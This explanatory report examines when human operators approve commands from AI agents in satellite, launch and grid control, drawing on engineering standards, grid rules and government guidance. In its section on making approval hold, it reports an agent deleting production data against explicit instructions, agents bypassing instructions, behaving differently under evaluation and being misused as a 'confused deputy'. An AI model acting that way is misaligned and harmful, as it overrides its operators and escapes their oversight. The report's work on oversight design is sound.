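# Operator approval of commands from autonomous agents in spacecraft, launch and power grid control

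## How commands reach spacecraft, rockets and power grids

Operator approval means that a person accepts a command before a spacecraft, a rocket or a piece of power grid equipment carries it out. A command is an instruction that changes the state of the equipment, for example by firing a thruster, starting an engine or opening a circuit breaker. Telemetry is the measurements and status reports, such as a battery voltage or the position of a switch, that equipment sends back to the people or software controlling it. The operator is the person on duty with authority to command the system, and the operating organisation is the space agency, launch company or utility responsible for it.

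Many commands in these fields are already automatic. AI agents are a newer source of commands. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and uses tools, which may include one that issues commands. An operating organisation that brings an agent into its control room needs to decide when a person should approve a command before it runs, and what telemetry it may share with its vendors, the outside companies that supply its equipment, software, cloud hosting or AI models.

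Both questions concern operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers often describe OT using the Purdue Model, which divides it into layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight other agencies from seven countries, uses a version with six levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers are at level 1, and the systems operators use to watch and command a process are at level 2. Level 3 covers a whole site or region, and levels 4 and 5 are ordinary business networks. According to the guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5. To open a breaker, an agent based on a large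 language model would have to reach from the business networks into level 2.

### A thruster command to a satellite

In late August 2019, US military tracking data pointed to a possible collision between Aeolus, a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite that measures wind, and a SpaceX Starlink satellite. The close approach was due at 11:02 UTC on 2 September. ESA (2019) published an account of the following days that covers every stage of a command.

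ESA's debris specialists calculated the probability of a collision from the expected miss distance, the geometry of the encounter and the uncertainty in both orbits. On the Thursday evening the probability passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for moving a satellite, and the team prepared a manoeuvre that would raise Aeolus by 350 metres. By Sunday the probability had climbed to about 1 in 1,000. The team made the final decision and sent the commands from the control centre in Germany. The thrusters fired on Monday at 10:14, 10:17 and 10:18 UTC, half an orbit before the predicted encounter. About half an hour after the encounter, the satellite made contact on schedule, which was the first sign that the manoeuvre had worked.

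People were involved at nearly every step of this chain, but nobody triggered the commands at 10:14 because they were already on board. Collision screening, at the start of the chain, is also largely automated, ESA says in a case study on space sustainability. A debris analyst monitors the results and alerts the flight control team when a risk is high.

ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a European standard for uncrewed spacecraft, sets rules for handling commands on board. Each command must carry a label showing whether it came from the ground or an onboard program. The spacecraft must reject invalid commands, such as those with the wrong length, at an acceptance check. The ground must be able to use telemetry to verify separately that the spacecraft accepted a command, routed it to the right unit and executed it.

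ECSS sets a stricter rule for functions that could permanently degrade the mission if they ran wrongly or at the wrong time. Such functions need at least two separate command actions, typically one to arm the function and one to execute it. Pyrotechnic devices are the standard's example. This protects against a single stray command, but it does not by itself require a second person, since one operator or one script can send both commands.

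How far ahead of the action a person decides depends on how much the spacecraft does alone. ECSS grades this in four levels:

- **E1:** the ground controls the mission in real time.
- **E2:** the spacecraft stores commands that people planned earlier and releases them at set times.
- **E3:** events on board can trigger operations.
- **E4:** the spacecraft replans its own operations to meet a goal.

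At E2 a person has chosen every command, perhaps days in advance, while at E4 a person may have chosen only the goal. At every level, the standard requires that each autonomous function can be switched on or off from the ground.

### A launch countdown

In a launch, people make decisions at a few formal points, and then a machine takes over. The countdown that NASA (2026) published for Artemis II, its crewed flight around the Moon, begins almost 50 hours before liftoff. About 11 hours before liftoff, the launch team decides "go" or "no-go" for filling the tanks. Later, during a planned pause, the launch director polls the team on whether to begin the terminal count, the last ten minutes before liftoff.

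NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) describe the countdown on 1 April 2026. At 5 p.m. there was a fault in communication with the flight termination system, the equipment that ends a rocket's flight when it threatens people on the ground. On Artemis II, engineers on the ground would send the termination signal, whereas some other rockets carry a computer that decides on its own. The launch could not go ahead without assurance that the system would work. Engineers devised a test, and by 5:15 they had resolved the problem. The launch director reported a unanimous "go" at 6:22. At 6:25 the ground launch sequencer, an automated system, took control, and the rocket lifted off at 6:35.

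NASA puts the sequencer's work at thousands of commands in the final minutes, including valve movements and changes between systems. Nobody approves these one by one. The poll approves the sequence as a whole, and from then on the launch team's remaining power is to stop it. That power becomes more costly to use as the clock runs down:

| Time left on the countdown clock | What happens if the team stops the clock |
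|---|---|
| At 6 minutes | The team can wait for nearly all of the remaining launch window |
| 6 minutes to 1 minute 30 seconds | The team can wait up to 3 minutes; after that the count returns to 10 minutes |
| 1 minute 30 seconds to the final handover | The count returns to 10 minutes, if the launch window allows |
| After the final handover, about 30 seconds before liftoff | The launch attempt is over for the day |

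At that final handover, control passes from the ground sequencer to the automated launch sequencer and the rocket's flight computer. The command to start the main engines comes about 20 seconds later.

### From the control room to a breaker or power plant

Power grid operators must continuously keep supply and demand in balance. They do so mainly with two tools, described in *eGridGPT*, a report from a US national laboratory (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system monitors and controls the equipment, and an energy management system calculates the grid's current state and its state after possible failures.

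A circuit breaker is a heavy switch that connects or disconnects a line. *As-Build Equipment Installation/Commissioning*, a worked example of grid control procedures, describes select-before-operate, a routine for commanding a breaker. The operator selects the breaker on a display and can issue the command to close or trip it only after the equipment reports that it has registered the selection. The selection also locks out other users for a set time, so that two people cannot command the same breaker at once.

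In the older of two wiring schemes that *Supervisory Control* describes, a small relay at the substation passes the command to the high-voltage equipment through a circuit that includes hardwired interlocks. The breaker moves, and its new position goes back to the SCADA system. Operators may also check the breaker's load. Under Snohomish PUD's *Substation Switching Procedures*, the rules of a utility in Washington State, the system operator who restores a substation closes the breakers through SCADA and then verifies that each one indicates closed and shows load. An employee at the site also verifies the breakers.

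Commands to power plants take a different path. Energy dispatch means telling power plants, batteries and other resources how much to produce or consume. PJM coordinates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States. A marked-up revision of its operating manual (PJM, 2026), with a stated effective date of 1 December 2026, describes several loops running at different speeds.

Every five minutes, an optimiser calculates the cheapest way to meet near-term demand without overloading transmission lines. It produces several solutions, and PJM's dispatchers select the best one. They can also correct the inputs, for example by adding megawatts to the demand forecast when they see it running low. PJM does not operate the plants, so it sends each plant owner a target output, which the owner converts into control signals for individual generating units.

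A faster loop handles the errors that remain. Every two seconds, a program calculates what grid engineers call the area control error (ACE), in megawatts:

ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S) − I_ME

The first bracket is the actual flow of power between the region and its neighbours minus the scheduled flow. The second is the actual grid frequency minus the scheduled frequency, and B is a setting that converts that difference into the region's share of the correction. The last term corrects for meter errors. If a region exports 100 megawatts more than scheduled while the frequency is on schedule and the meters are accurate, its ACE is +100 and its plants should produce less. PJM smooths the ACE into a regulation signal and sends it to the owners of the plants that provide regulation.

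Power grids also have a layer of control below the two-second one. A generator's governor, the device that regulates its output, responds to changes in the locally measured frequency. The response begins within seconds and needs no instruction from a control room.

### Where the person stands

These chains contain three different arrangements for human control. They differ most clearly in what happens when the operator does nothing.

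Under approval before execution, a proposed command does not run until an operator accepts it. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, built this arrangement for an AI agent at the German Aerospace Center, using a NASA satellite simulator. When the agent's plan includes a command, a panel on the operator's screen shows the command, its settings and the agent's reason for proposing it. For example, the agent might propose switching off a non-essential device because the low-power procedure calls for it. The agent waits until the operator clicks "Confirm" or "Reject".

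Under a veto window, a command runs after a set time unless an operator stops it, which is possible only while the operator can reach the equipment. ESA describes a case in which Swarm-B, one of its Earth observation satellites, faced a close pass by a piece of debris about 15 centimetres across. At 08:51, the flight control team uploaded commands to fire the thrusters automatically that evening. New tracking data then showed that the risk had fallen below the mission's threshold. The team met at 11:40 and decided within about a quarter of an hour to cancel the manoeuvre. Although the thrusters were not due to fire until the evening, the team's last contact with the satellite before then was a 12-minute pass over a ground station starting at 12:00, which they used to disable the commands.

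With pre-authorised limits, people set bounds in advance, and software may act within them without an operator reviewing any individual command. PJM's regulation service works this way. Under the revised manual, PJM assigns a plant a number of megawatts of regulation, upward, downward or both, and the regulation signal then moves the plant's output within that range. The human decisions are the market rules, the owner's offer and the size of the assignment.

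Real systems combine the three forms of control. The Artemis II poll was an approval before execution, but the period after it resembled a veto window in which stopping the launch became increasingly disruptive. PJM's dispatchers choose among five-minute dispatch solutions, while the two-second control signal runs automatically within its limits.

### Relays, optimisers and AI agents

"Automation" and "AI" are loose words in control rooms, and they cover software that needs quite different kinds of supervision.

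The oldest kind is fixed automatic control. A protective relay measures current or voltage on a line and trips a breaker when the readings match a fault condition that engineers set beforehand. Many relays are now small computers, and EEPower's *Substation Components Part 7* lists them among the core protection and control devices on a substation's local network. Safe mode is another example. A spacecraft can enter this protective state by itself and sustain it for a specified period, while keeping communications open so that operators can recover the spacecraft. A launch sequencer is also fixed automatic control, with a much longer sequence. In each case, people define the response in advance and can test it against the conditions that should trigger it.

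An optimiser, such as PJM's five-minute dispatch program, is less constrained. Its answers change with demand, fuel offers and the state of the network, and no one writes them in advance. But people have limited those answers to output targets, reserve commitments and prices, so the program cannot propose opening a breaker or telephoning a power plant instead.

An AI agent chooses which steps to take. When asked to diagnose a power problem, Campanelli and Hiebl's agent can search the written procedures, read current telemetry, form a plan and pick a command to propose. The order of these steps is not scripted, and the same request can produce different plans because, as CISA explains, engineers usually build some randomness into the output of language models.

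These three differ in what they can do as well as in how much human approval they need, so ranking them by approval alone would be a mistake. A relay acts without approval but can do very little, while the agent in the simulator can propose many different commands but needs a click for each one. Some AI tools in control rooms cannot issue commands. The assistant that Choi and colleagues designed for grid operators suggests actions and leaves the decision to a person, partly because the software cannot be legally accountable.

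All of these programs need telemetry, and where they run affects who else can see it. Campanelli and Hiebl kept their language model on local computers, partly for data privacy. In *Control Room of the Future*, an update on the grid project, Choi (2026) summarizes the utilities' position on outside hosting as "No cloud" and describes an alarm tool whose AI model also runs on the premises.

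## What laws, standards and official guidance say about who may command

Some rules on who may command these systems are binding law. Others are engineering standards, which bind a company once a customer writes them into a contract, or official advice that operating organisations are free to ignore. The grid rules discussed below are binding, but they date from 2015 and concern people giving instructions to other people. The joint government guidance on AI in control systems, from 2025 and 2026, is voluntary.

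### Contract standards for spacecraft

ECSS standards bind a spacecraft manufacturer by contract rather than by law. A customer such as ESA includes them in the contract and can adapt the requirements to the mission.

Under the ECSS rule on separate arm and execute actions, an operating organisation could let an AI agent arm a pyrotechnic device and reserve the execute command for an operator. It could also give the agent both commands, but the two steps would then not protect against a bad decision by the agent.

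The ECSS standard also does not treat approval of every command as normal, since its highest level of autonomy leaves planning to the spacecraft. The on-off control it requires for every autonomous function lets operators intervene, but only if they have contact with the spacecraft, as the Swarm-B team needed to cancel its manoeuvre.

### Operating Instructions on the power grid

North American grid rules are more explicit about who gives a command. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards* (2015), a legally binding final rule under the Federal Power Act, approved two NERC standards, including COM-002-4, which covers how control room staff communicate.

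COM-002-4 relies on the defined term "Operating Instruction". FERC quotes the definition as a "command by operating personnel responsible for the Real-time operation" of the interconnected grid. NERC certifies the operators who make these real-time decisions.

NERC's *COM-002-4*, in the version attached to a British Columbia order, requires three-part communication for spoken "two-party, person-to-person" instructions. For example, if an operator telephones a substation and tells the person there to open a particular breaker, that person repeats the instruction and the operator confirms that the repetition is correct. If it is wrong, or if the receiver asks, the operator can issue the instruction again. The standard also requires English for spoken and written instructions unless the parties agree otherwise, though an organisation may use another language internally.

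FERC describes a flexible approach to enforcement when staff omit three-part communication in normal operation and a "zero-tolerance" approach when they omit it during an emergency. The standard also requires training for those who issue and receive instructions.

Repeating an instruction catches a misheard breaker number, but it does not test whether opening the breaker is a good idea. Another standard, IRO-001-4, comes closer to providing such a test. It covers reliability coordinators, the organisations that oversee grid reliability across a wide area. The text that NERC filed with FERC requires a reliability coordinator to address reliability problems by acting directly or by issuing Operating Instructions. An organisation that receives an instruction must comply unless it physically cannot, or unless complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It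 must tell the coordinator if it cannot carry out the instruction.

The receiving organisation therefore has a limited duty to check an instruction before carrying it out. A power plant that knows one of its units is damaged can refuse an instruction to run that unit harder. Under the standard, refusing for a weaker reason is a "severe" violation, as is a coordinator's failure to act, and neither violation has a lesser category.

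### Could an AI agent issue an Operating Instruction?

As the definition is worded, an AI agent cannot issue an Operating Instruction by itself, because software is not "operating personnel". If an agent drafts an instruction and an operator reads, accepts and sends it, the instruction is the operator's. The same message does not meet the definition if the agent sends it to a power plant unprompted.

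The duty to comply under IRO-001-4 applies to Operating Instructions, so a plant that received a message from an agent would have grounds to ask whether it had to act. In an emergency, asking would delay its response. Giving the agent a synthetic voice and a telephone line would not solve this, because the rules for spoken instructions assume a person at each end, with the issuer judging whether the receiver has understood.

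The argument that an agent is just another tool through which operating personnel act is persuasive for a fixed script, where the operator knows which commands will follow. Operators already issue commands through software, and nobody thinks a SCADA system is the author of a command to open a breaker. The argument is much weaker for an agent that chooses the command, since the operator may have specified only a goal, such as relieving an overloaded line.

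None of this bans software from commanding equipment directly. The definition identifies one type of command, and the communication rules attached to it govern how people exchange such commands. Those rules do not address an agent that opens a breaker through SCADA without instructing anyone. But a utility could not treat this gap as permission, because it would still have to meet every other reliability standard, and the duties in IRO-001-4 fall on organisations whatever tools they use.

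Automatic dispatch signals, such as PJM's regulation signal, are a more familiar case of the same issue. Certrec's *NERC Terminology Glossary*, a compliance firm's copy of the official terms, defines automatic generation control, which produces these signals, as a process. No operator issues the individual signals, so the most natural reading is that they are not Operating Instructions. The communication rules would also make little sense for them, because nobody could repeat back every value of a signal that changes every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day.

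In PJM's five-minute dispatch, a program calculates the numbers, but when a dispatcher selects a solution, that choice changes the output of particular plants. This looks more like a command by operating personnel. A dispatcher who telephones a plant and orders it to change its output is clearly giving such a command.

A great deal of automatic control already operates alongside the existing rules. But people designed the regulation signal for one purpose and limited its range in advance. An agent that can choose among many types of command lacks those limits, so the exclusion of automatic signals from the definition is a poor reason to exclude an agent's commands too.

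### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), but its disclaimer states that following it is voluntary.

Two of its recommendations bear most directly on command authority. The first is to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", which the agencies justify on grounds of safety and latency (the delay before a system responds). This does not prohibit such control, and the agencies do not specify how much is acceptable.

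The other, firmer recommendation is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies are concerned that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, and that it can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer. They use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people or property.

The two recommendations differ in scope. If a language model proposes changing the output of two power plants to save money, and both plants are well within their limits, that may not be a safety decision, but the advice on active control would still apply. Deciding whether a line is safe for a repair crew to touch is clearly a safety decision. Adding an approval click might not satisfy the agencies' advice in that case, because if the operator relies on the model's judgement that the line is dead, the model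 has in practice made the decision.

CISA also distinguishes passive from active AI. A passive system makes recommendations, which an operating organisation can feed into its existing process for reviewing changes. CISA's example is a system with read-only access to equipment data that recommends when to take a machine out of service for maintenance. An active system influences control directly, and CISA urges caution with such systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

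When AI updates control logic, the rules by which controllers act, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in. They do not insist that a person approve every change. For example, an AI system might adjust a transformer's cooling by itself, but pause and call an operator if a separate temperature sensor disagreed with its readings. This approach authorises actions within set limits in advance and requires approval for anything outside them.

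The agencies expect human operators to supply context, detect errors and keep up skills that they will need in an emergency. In the same guidance, they warn that relying on AI can erode manual skills and reduce operators' awareness of what is happening, and that false alarms can distract them. To counter this, they recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses. Without such evidence, operators would have only the AI's account of the situation, which is a poor basis for approving its commands.

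The guidance also recommends that operating organisations prepare for AI failures by setting thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems, and by making sure they can fall back on traditional automation or manual control. They should record AI decisions under an identity separate from those of human users and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell which commands came from the AI. They should also agree with vendors on the conditions for switching AI features on and off, and keep control of the switching themselves.

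Formal certification is a further obstacle. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure, and that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for ordinary IT. An operator's approval does not solve either problem. CISA and its partner agencies still hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety".

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

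On 1 May 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published advice specifically on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It has five co-authoring agencies, including CISA. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as the first guidance on agentic AI from the "Five Eyes", as these five allied countries are known. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's announcement (2026) describes its contents as recommendations.

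The guidance is aimed partly at critical infrastructure, but it discusses bringing agents into IT environments and refers readers to the 2025 guidance for governance in operational technology. Its examples of actions that need human review therefore come from IT: system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. Grid and satellite operators have to work out the equivalents for their own systems.

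#### Which actions need approval

The agencies start by advising organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out most of the commands that matter in spacecraft, launch and grid control. Firing a thruster, for example, is not a low-risk task, even with an operator's approval.

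But the same document also says that organisations should prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval, and should design systems so that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself. This is compatible with the document's other advice if approval is a safeguard on an agent given low-risk work. For example, an agent that summarises alarms might conclude that a breaker should open, and the approval step would stop it from acting on that conclusion. The two pieces of advice are harder to reconcile if an organisation deploys an agent specifically to propose hazardous commands.

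The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which ones need safeguards. This works reasonably well outside IT. Drafting a shift report from telemetry has little direct impact, and a person can correct the draft. An operator can often close a breaker again after it has been opened, but customers may lose power in between. A thruster firing uses propellant that no later command can recover.

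The agencies say that system designers or operators should decide when human approval is necessary, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. Otherwise an agent could misjudge a command as minor and send it without review. "Operators" here means those who run the AI system, who may not be the people on duty in the control room. It would make sense for a utility or space agency to involve both groups in the decision.

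Besides approval, the guidance recommends that people be able to watch and interrupt an agent as it works, and to audit and reverse its actions afterwards. These later controls are less dependable for physical equipment, because an operator cannot interrupt a breaker that has already tripped and an audit does not restore a lost satellite.

The agencies also suggest that agents check one another. Actions with moderate stakes would need approval from several agents, and those with high stakes would also need a person's approval. Relying on agents alone for moderate-stakes actions calls for caution, because one of the guidance's own scenarios describes agents that accept another agent's false output as true and so spread the error through the whole system. Agreement among agents is also weak evidence that an action is correct if they share a model or the same faulty telemetry.

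#### Making the approval step hold

An instruction telling an agent to ask before acting is not a reliable approval step. Crowell & Moring describe a case in which a company's agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, despite explicit instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands. The agencies also warn that agents may bypass their instructions and may behave differently during evaluations. They recommend regularly testing whether an agent can evade safeguards, including human review.

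The guidance therefore recommends controls that an agent cannot override. Several of them concern credentials, the digital keys that let software use a system:

- Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions that its task requires.
- Agents should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them.
- Authorised commands should carry a cryptographic signature, which lets the receiving system verify their origin.
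- Agents should not be able to change their own permissions.

In a control room, such measures could make approval a technical condition for sending a command. The agent would have no key of its own for operating breakers. When the operator accepted a proposal, a separate system would issue a key for that command alone, and the key would expire after use. This would not prevent the agent from making bad proposals.

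The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise checking authorisation at every request. If software checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated permission. Checking every time is also useful when there is no attacker. Opening a breaker may be harmless in the morning but cut off power to a town in the afternoon, after another line has gone out of service. An operator's approval should not carry over when conditions change in this way.

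The guidance also describes a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few permissions uses to do what they could not do themselves. In its example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. In another scenario, a malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs security updates to clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent does so because its own permissions allow it.

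On a power grid, an engineer without switching authority might ask an agent to isolate a piece of equipment. If the system checks only the agent's permissions, the engineer can open breakers through the agent. The operator's approval screen would need to show who made the original request, as well as the command and the agent's reasons for it.

#### Loosening approval over time

The guidance recommends gradual deployment, in which an organisation expands an agent's access and independence as evaluations support it, and withdraws them after failures. An agent might begin in a test environment, then propose commands, and later execute some of them within pre-authorised limits. The agencies do not say how many correct proposals would justify each step, so two organisations could follow the same advice and end up with very different arrangements.

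They also recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is a sensible default for office software, but in OT a stopped agent can itself be a hazard. If an agent balancing supply and demand stopped, the imbalance would grow. The 2025 guidance handles this better by calling for a return to conventional automation or manual control.

### From advice to obligation

Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. Crowell & Moring reports that the US Department of Defense plans mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress directed the department to draw on existing reference documents as far as feasible. The firm thinks the 2026 guidance may inform those requirements. Advice on human approval could then become a condition of sale for vendors. China's own policy on AI agents, issued on 8 May 2026, sets out safety principles while promoting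 rapid adoption.

The EU AI Act, which is already law, classifies certain AI systems as high-risk, including some highly autonomous agents, and requires human oversight of them, according to Crowell & Moring's summary. Oversight is broader than approval, because a person who monitors an agent and can stop it is overseeing it even if they approve none of its commands.

The electricity research organisation EPRI has launched SAFERai.power, an initiative to assess AI before utilities use it in critical grid applications. T&D World, a trade publication, reports that the initiative will produce a risk framework, templates for documenting the risks of AI systems and an open-source assessment toolkit. The framework will cover levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use. That could help with a weakness of the government guidance, which leaves each utility to decide what counts as high-impact.

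The more than 25 founding members include NERC, PJM and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which coordinates another large part of the North American grid. Their membership gives the framework a good chance of influencing practice, but it is not a reliability standard. A utility that scored well on the toolkit would gain no legal authority to let an agent issue Operating Instructions.

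### Approval of each command, or the power to intervene

These texts set different requirements for the people in charge, and the strictest approval requirement is in a nonbinding document.

| Text | Force | Role of a person |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS operability standard | Binding where a contract includes it | Can switch each autonomous function on or off |
| NERC's COM-002-4 | Binding law in the United States | Issues each Operating Instruction and confirms spoken ones |
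| CISA's 2025 guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary | Takes part in critical decisions, with limits on unsupervised AI control |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2026 guidance on agents | Voluntary | Approves each high-impact action in advance |
| EU AI Act, as Crowell & Moring summarise it | Binding law | Oversees high-risk AI systems |

Of the binding texts in the table, COM-002-4 comes closest to requiring a human decision for each command. But that requirement follows from a definition that predates AI agents, and it concerns instructions between people. A utility that wants operators to approve an agent's SCADA commands will have to write that rule itself and list the commands it covers.

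Rules on who may command will also have to consider how quickly each command must take effect. The 2025 guidance gives latency as a reason to keep AI from controlling equipment unsupervised, but waiting for a person's approval also adds delay. If a fault can damage equipment before an operator has time to read a proposed command, a command that requires approval will arrive too late.

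## What an approval step can catch, and when it is too slow

Government guidance leaves each operating organisation to decide which of an agent's commands need approval. Safety engineers faced a similar question long before AI agents, when ordinary software began to control dangerous equipment. One answer is in the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), which ranks software by how much control it has over hazardous equipment. An approval step can lower the ranking.

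The 2012 edition remains in use with one amendment, Change 1, from September 2023. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon presentation, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition would follow only if the group recommended one and a standards council approved it. *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (Arnold Engineering Development Complex, 2026), the safety rules of a US Air Force test centre, still cites the amended edition and reprints its software categories.

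### The software categories, applied to a thruster command

Engineers usually rate a hazard by the severity of its outcome and its probability. For software, the standard does not rely on probability alone, because engineers cannot estimate it from historical data as they can for hardware. It looks instead at severity and at how much control the software has, in five categories:

- **Category 1, autonomous:** the software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can reliably step in to prevent an accident.
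- **Category 2, semi-autonomous:** the software controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in.
- **Category 3, redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues commands, but a "control entity", such as an operator, must complete them.
- **Category 4, influential:** the software supplies information for decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it.
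- **Category 5, no safety impact:** the software neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information.

Category and severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum analysis and testing. For example, an AI agent might command a thruster to move a satellite away from debris. A burn in the wrong direction could cause a collision, and losing a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars counts as catastrophic, the highest of four severity classes.

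| How the agent takes part in the burn | Category | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fires the thruster while the satellite is out of contact | 1 | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| It schedules the burn, and an independent mechanism has time to cancel | 2 | 1 | The same |
| It proposes the burn, and an operator must confirm it | 3 | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
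| It supplies background information for planning the burn | 4 | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |

At this severity, requiring approval removes only code analysis from the required work, and a veto window does not reduce the work at all. At "critical", one class lower, each step from category 1 to category 4 reduces the required work. If the worst outcome is a loss of less than $100,000, such as a few hours of missed observations, the index is 4 in every row and safety-specific testing is enough.

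The code analysis is particularly hard to do for AI agents. An engineer can read a launch sequencer's code, but nobody can review line by line the billions of learned numbers that produce a language model's behaviour. An approval step would therefore spare a programme the analysis it is least able to do, which makes the step attractive even if the operator checks badly. A programme that skips required work can still go ahead, but it must document a "high" risk at index 1 or a "serious" risk at index 2 and seek formal acceptance of it.

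Category 3 also requires independent safeguards for each defined hazard, more than one source of safety information, and a response fast enough for the situation. If the operator sees only the agent's summary and a "Confirm" button, there is no second source of information, so the command belongs in category 2 at best and the index returns to 1.

The Department of Defense also ranks types of safeguard, from removing a hazard by design down to procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. An approval rule that exists only in a staff manual is a procedure, so it ranks last. A technical lock that blocks the command until someone approves it is stronger, though it still depends on that person's judgement.

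Arnold Engineering Development Complex relies even less on operator approval. Its rules classify "serious" software risk as "high", so a potentially catastrophic command needs the full set of analyses, including code analysis, whether or not an operator confirms it.

### How many harmful commands still run

The categories do not estimate how many bad commands an operator will stop. A simple formula does:

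harmful commands that run each day = n × e × (1 − c)

Here n is the number of commands the agent proposes each day, e is the share that are harmful, and c is the share of harmful commands that the operator catches.

The number of harmful commands that run depends heavily on c. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands a day and one in 1,000 is harmful (e = 0.001). Without review, 0.2 harmful commands run each day, or one every five days. An operator who catches 90% of them (c = 0.9) reduces this to 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days. If the operator grows careless after weeks of good proposals and catches only 30%, the rate rises sevenfold to 0.14 a day, or about one a week, even though the agent is no worse than before.

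Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications at between 0.001 and 0.1. If approving commands is similar to that work, c would lie between 0.9 and 0.999, but only experiments can show whether people reviewing an AI agent's proposals are that reliable. The rules also say that when the safeguard is a human, engineers may not rate the resulting accident as rarer than "occasional", defined as one failure in 100 to 999 cycles, however capable the operator is.

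The number of commands matters too. At 2,000 commands a day, an operator who still catches 90% of harmful commands lets through 0.2 a day, the same number that would run if 200 commands a day went unreviewed. That catch rate would also be hard to maintain, because spending one minute on each command would take more than 33 hours a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that, for agents in general, people cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer. It recommends approval at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

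### When the operator sees the same faulty telemetry

The catch rate can be low even when operators are careful, because they may be checking commands against the same faulty data the agent used. Suppose a faulty sensor on a satellite shows a low battery voltage, and the agent proposes switching off a heater to save power. The operator checks the voltage, sees the same false reading and approves the command. The propellant line that the heater was protecting then freezes.

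Reliability engineers have equations for checks that are not independent. They come from a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, which introduced the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one expression. If a second task fails with probability k on its own, and a is its degree of dependence on an earlier task, then:

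probability that the second task fails after the first has failed = a + (1 − a) × k

Applied to approval, the first failure is the agent's harmful proposal and the second is the operator's failure to catch it. The catch rate is then c = (1 − a) × (1 − k). With k = 0.1 and the illustrative 200 commands a day, the handbook's five levels of dependence give these results:

| Dependence | a | Catch rate c | Harmful commands run each day |
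|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 90% | 0.02 |
| Low | 5% | 85.5% | 0.029 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 77% | 0.046 |
| High | 50% | 45% | 0.11 |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 0.2 |

When the operator makes the same mistake as the agent on every harmful proposal, approval has no effect on safety. If half of all harmful proposals come from false readings that the operator also sees, and the operator catches none of those but 90% of the rest, the overall catch rate is 45%.

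These values of a are weakly supported. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, but engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park studied students operating a simulated nuclear plant, and their preliminary estimates of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The same student also performed both actions, so the results apply to an agent and an operator only by analogy.

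Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the control interface. This still suggests that a satellite operator would do better to check a low voltage against something the agent did not use, such as a second sensor or the current from the solar panels, than to open the agent's own data in a larger window.

### The cost of refusing good commands

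Operators also refuse commands they should accept. In the example, 199.8 of the 200 daily commands are harmless. An operator who wrongly refuses 1% of these blocks about two harmless commands a day and catches 0.18 harmful ones. That is 11 wrong refusals for each catch. On these numbers, approval is worthwhile only if running a harmful command does more than 11 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one, before counting the operator's time and any delay. If c is 0.3, the ratio rises to 33.

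A command that could destroy a satellite usually passes this test, while one that downloads a routine file does not. But rejecting a necessary collision-avoidance burn can do as much harm as approving a bad one, and an operator who waits too long to approve it has in effect rejected it.

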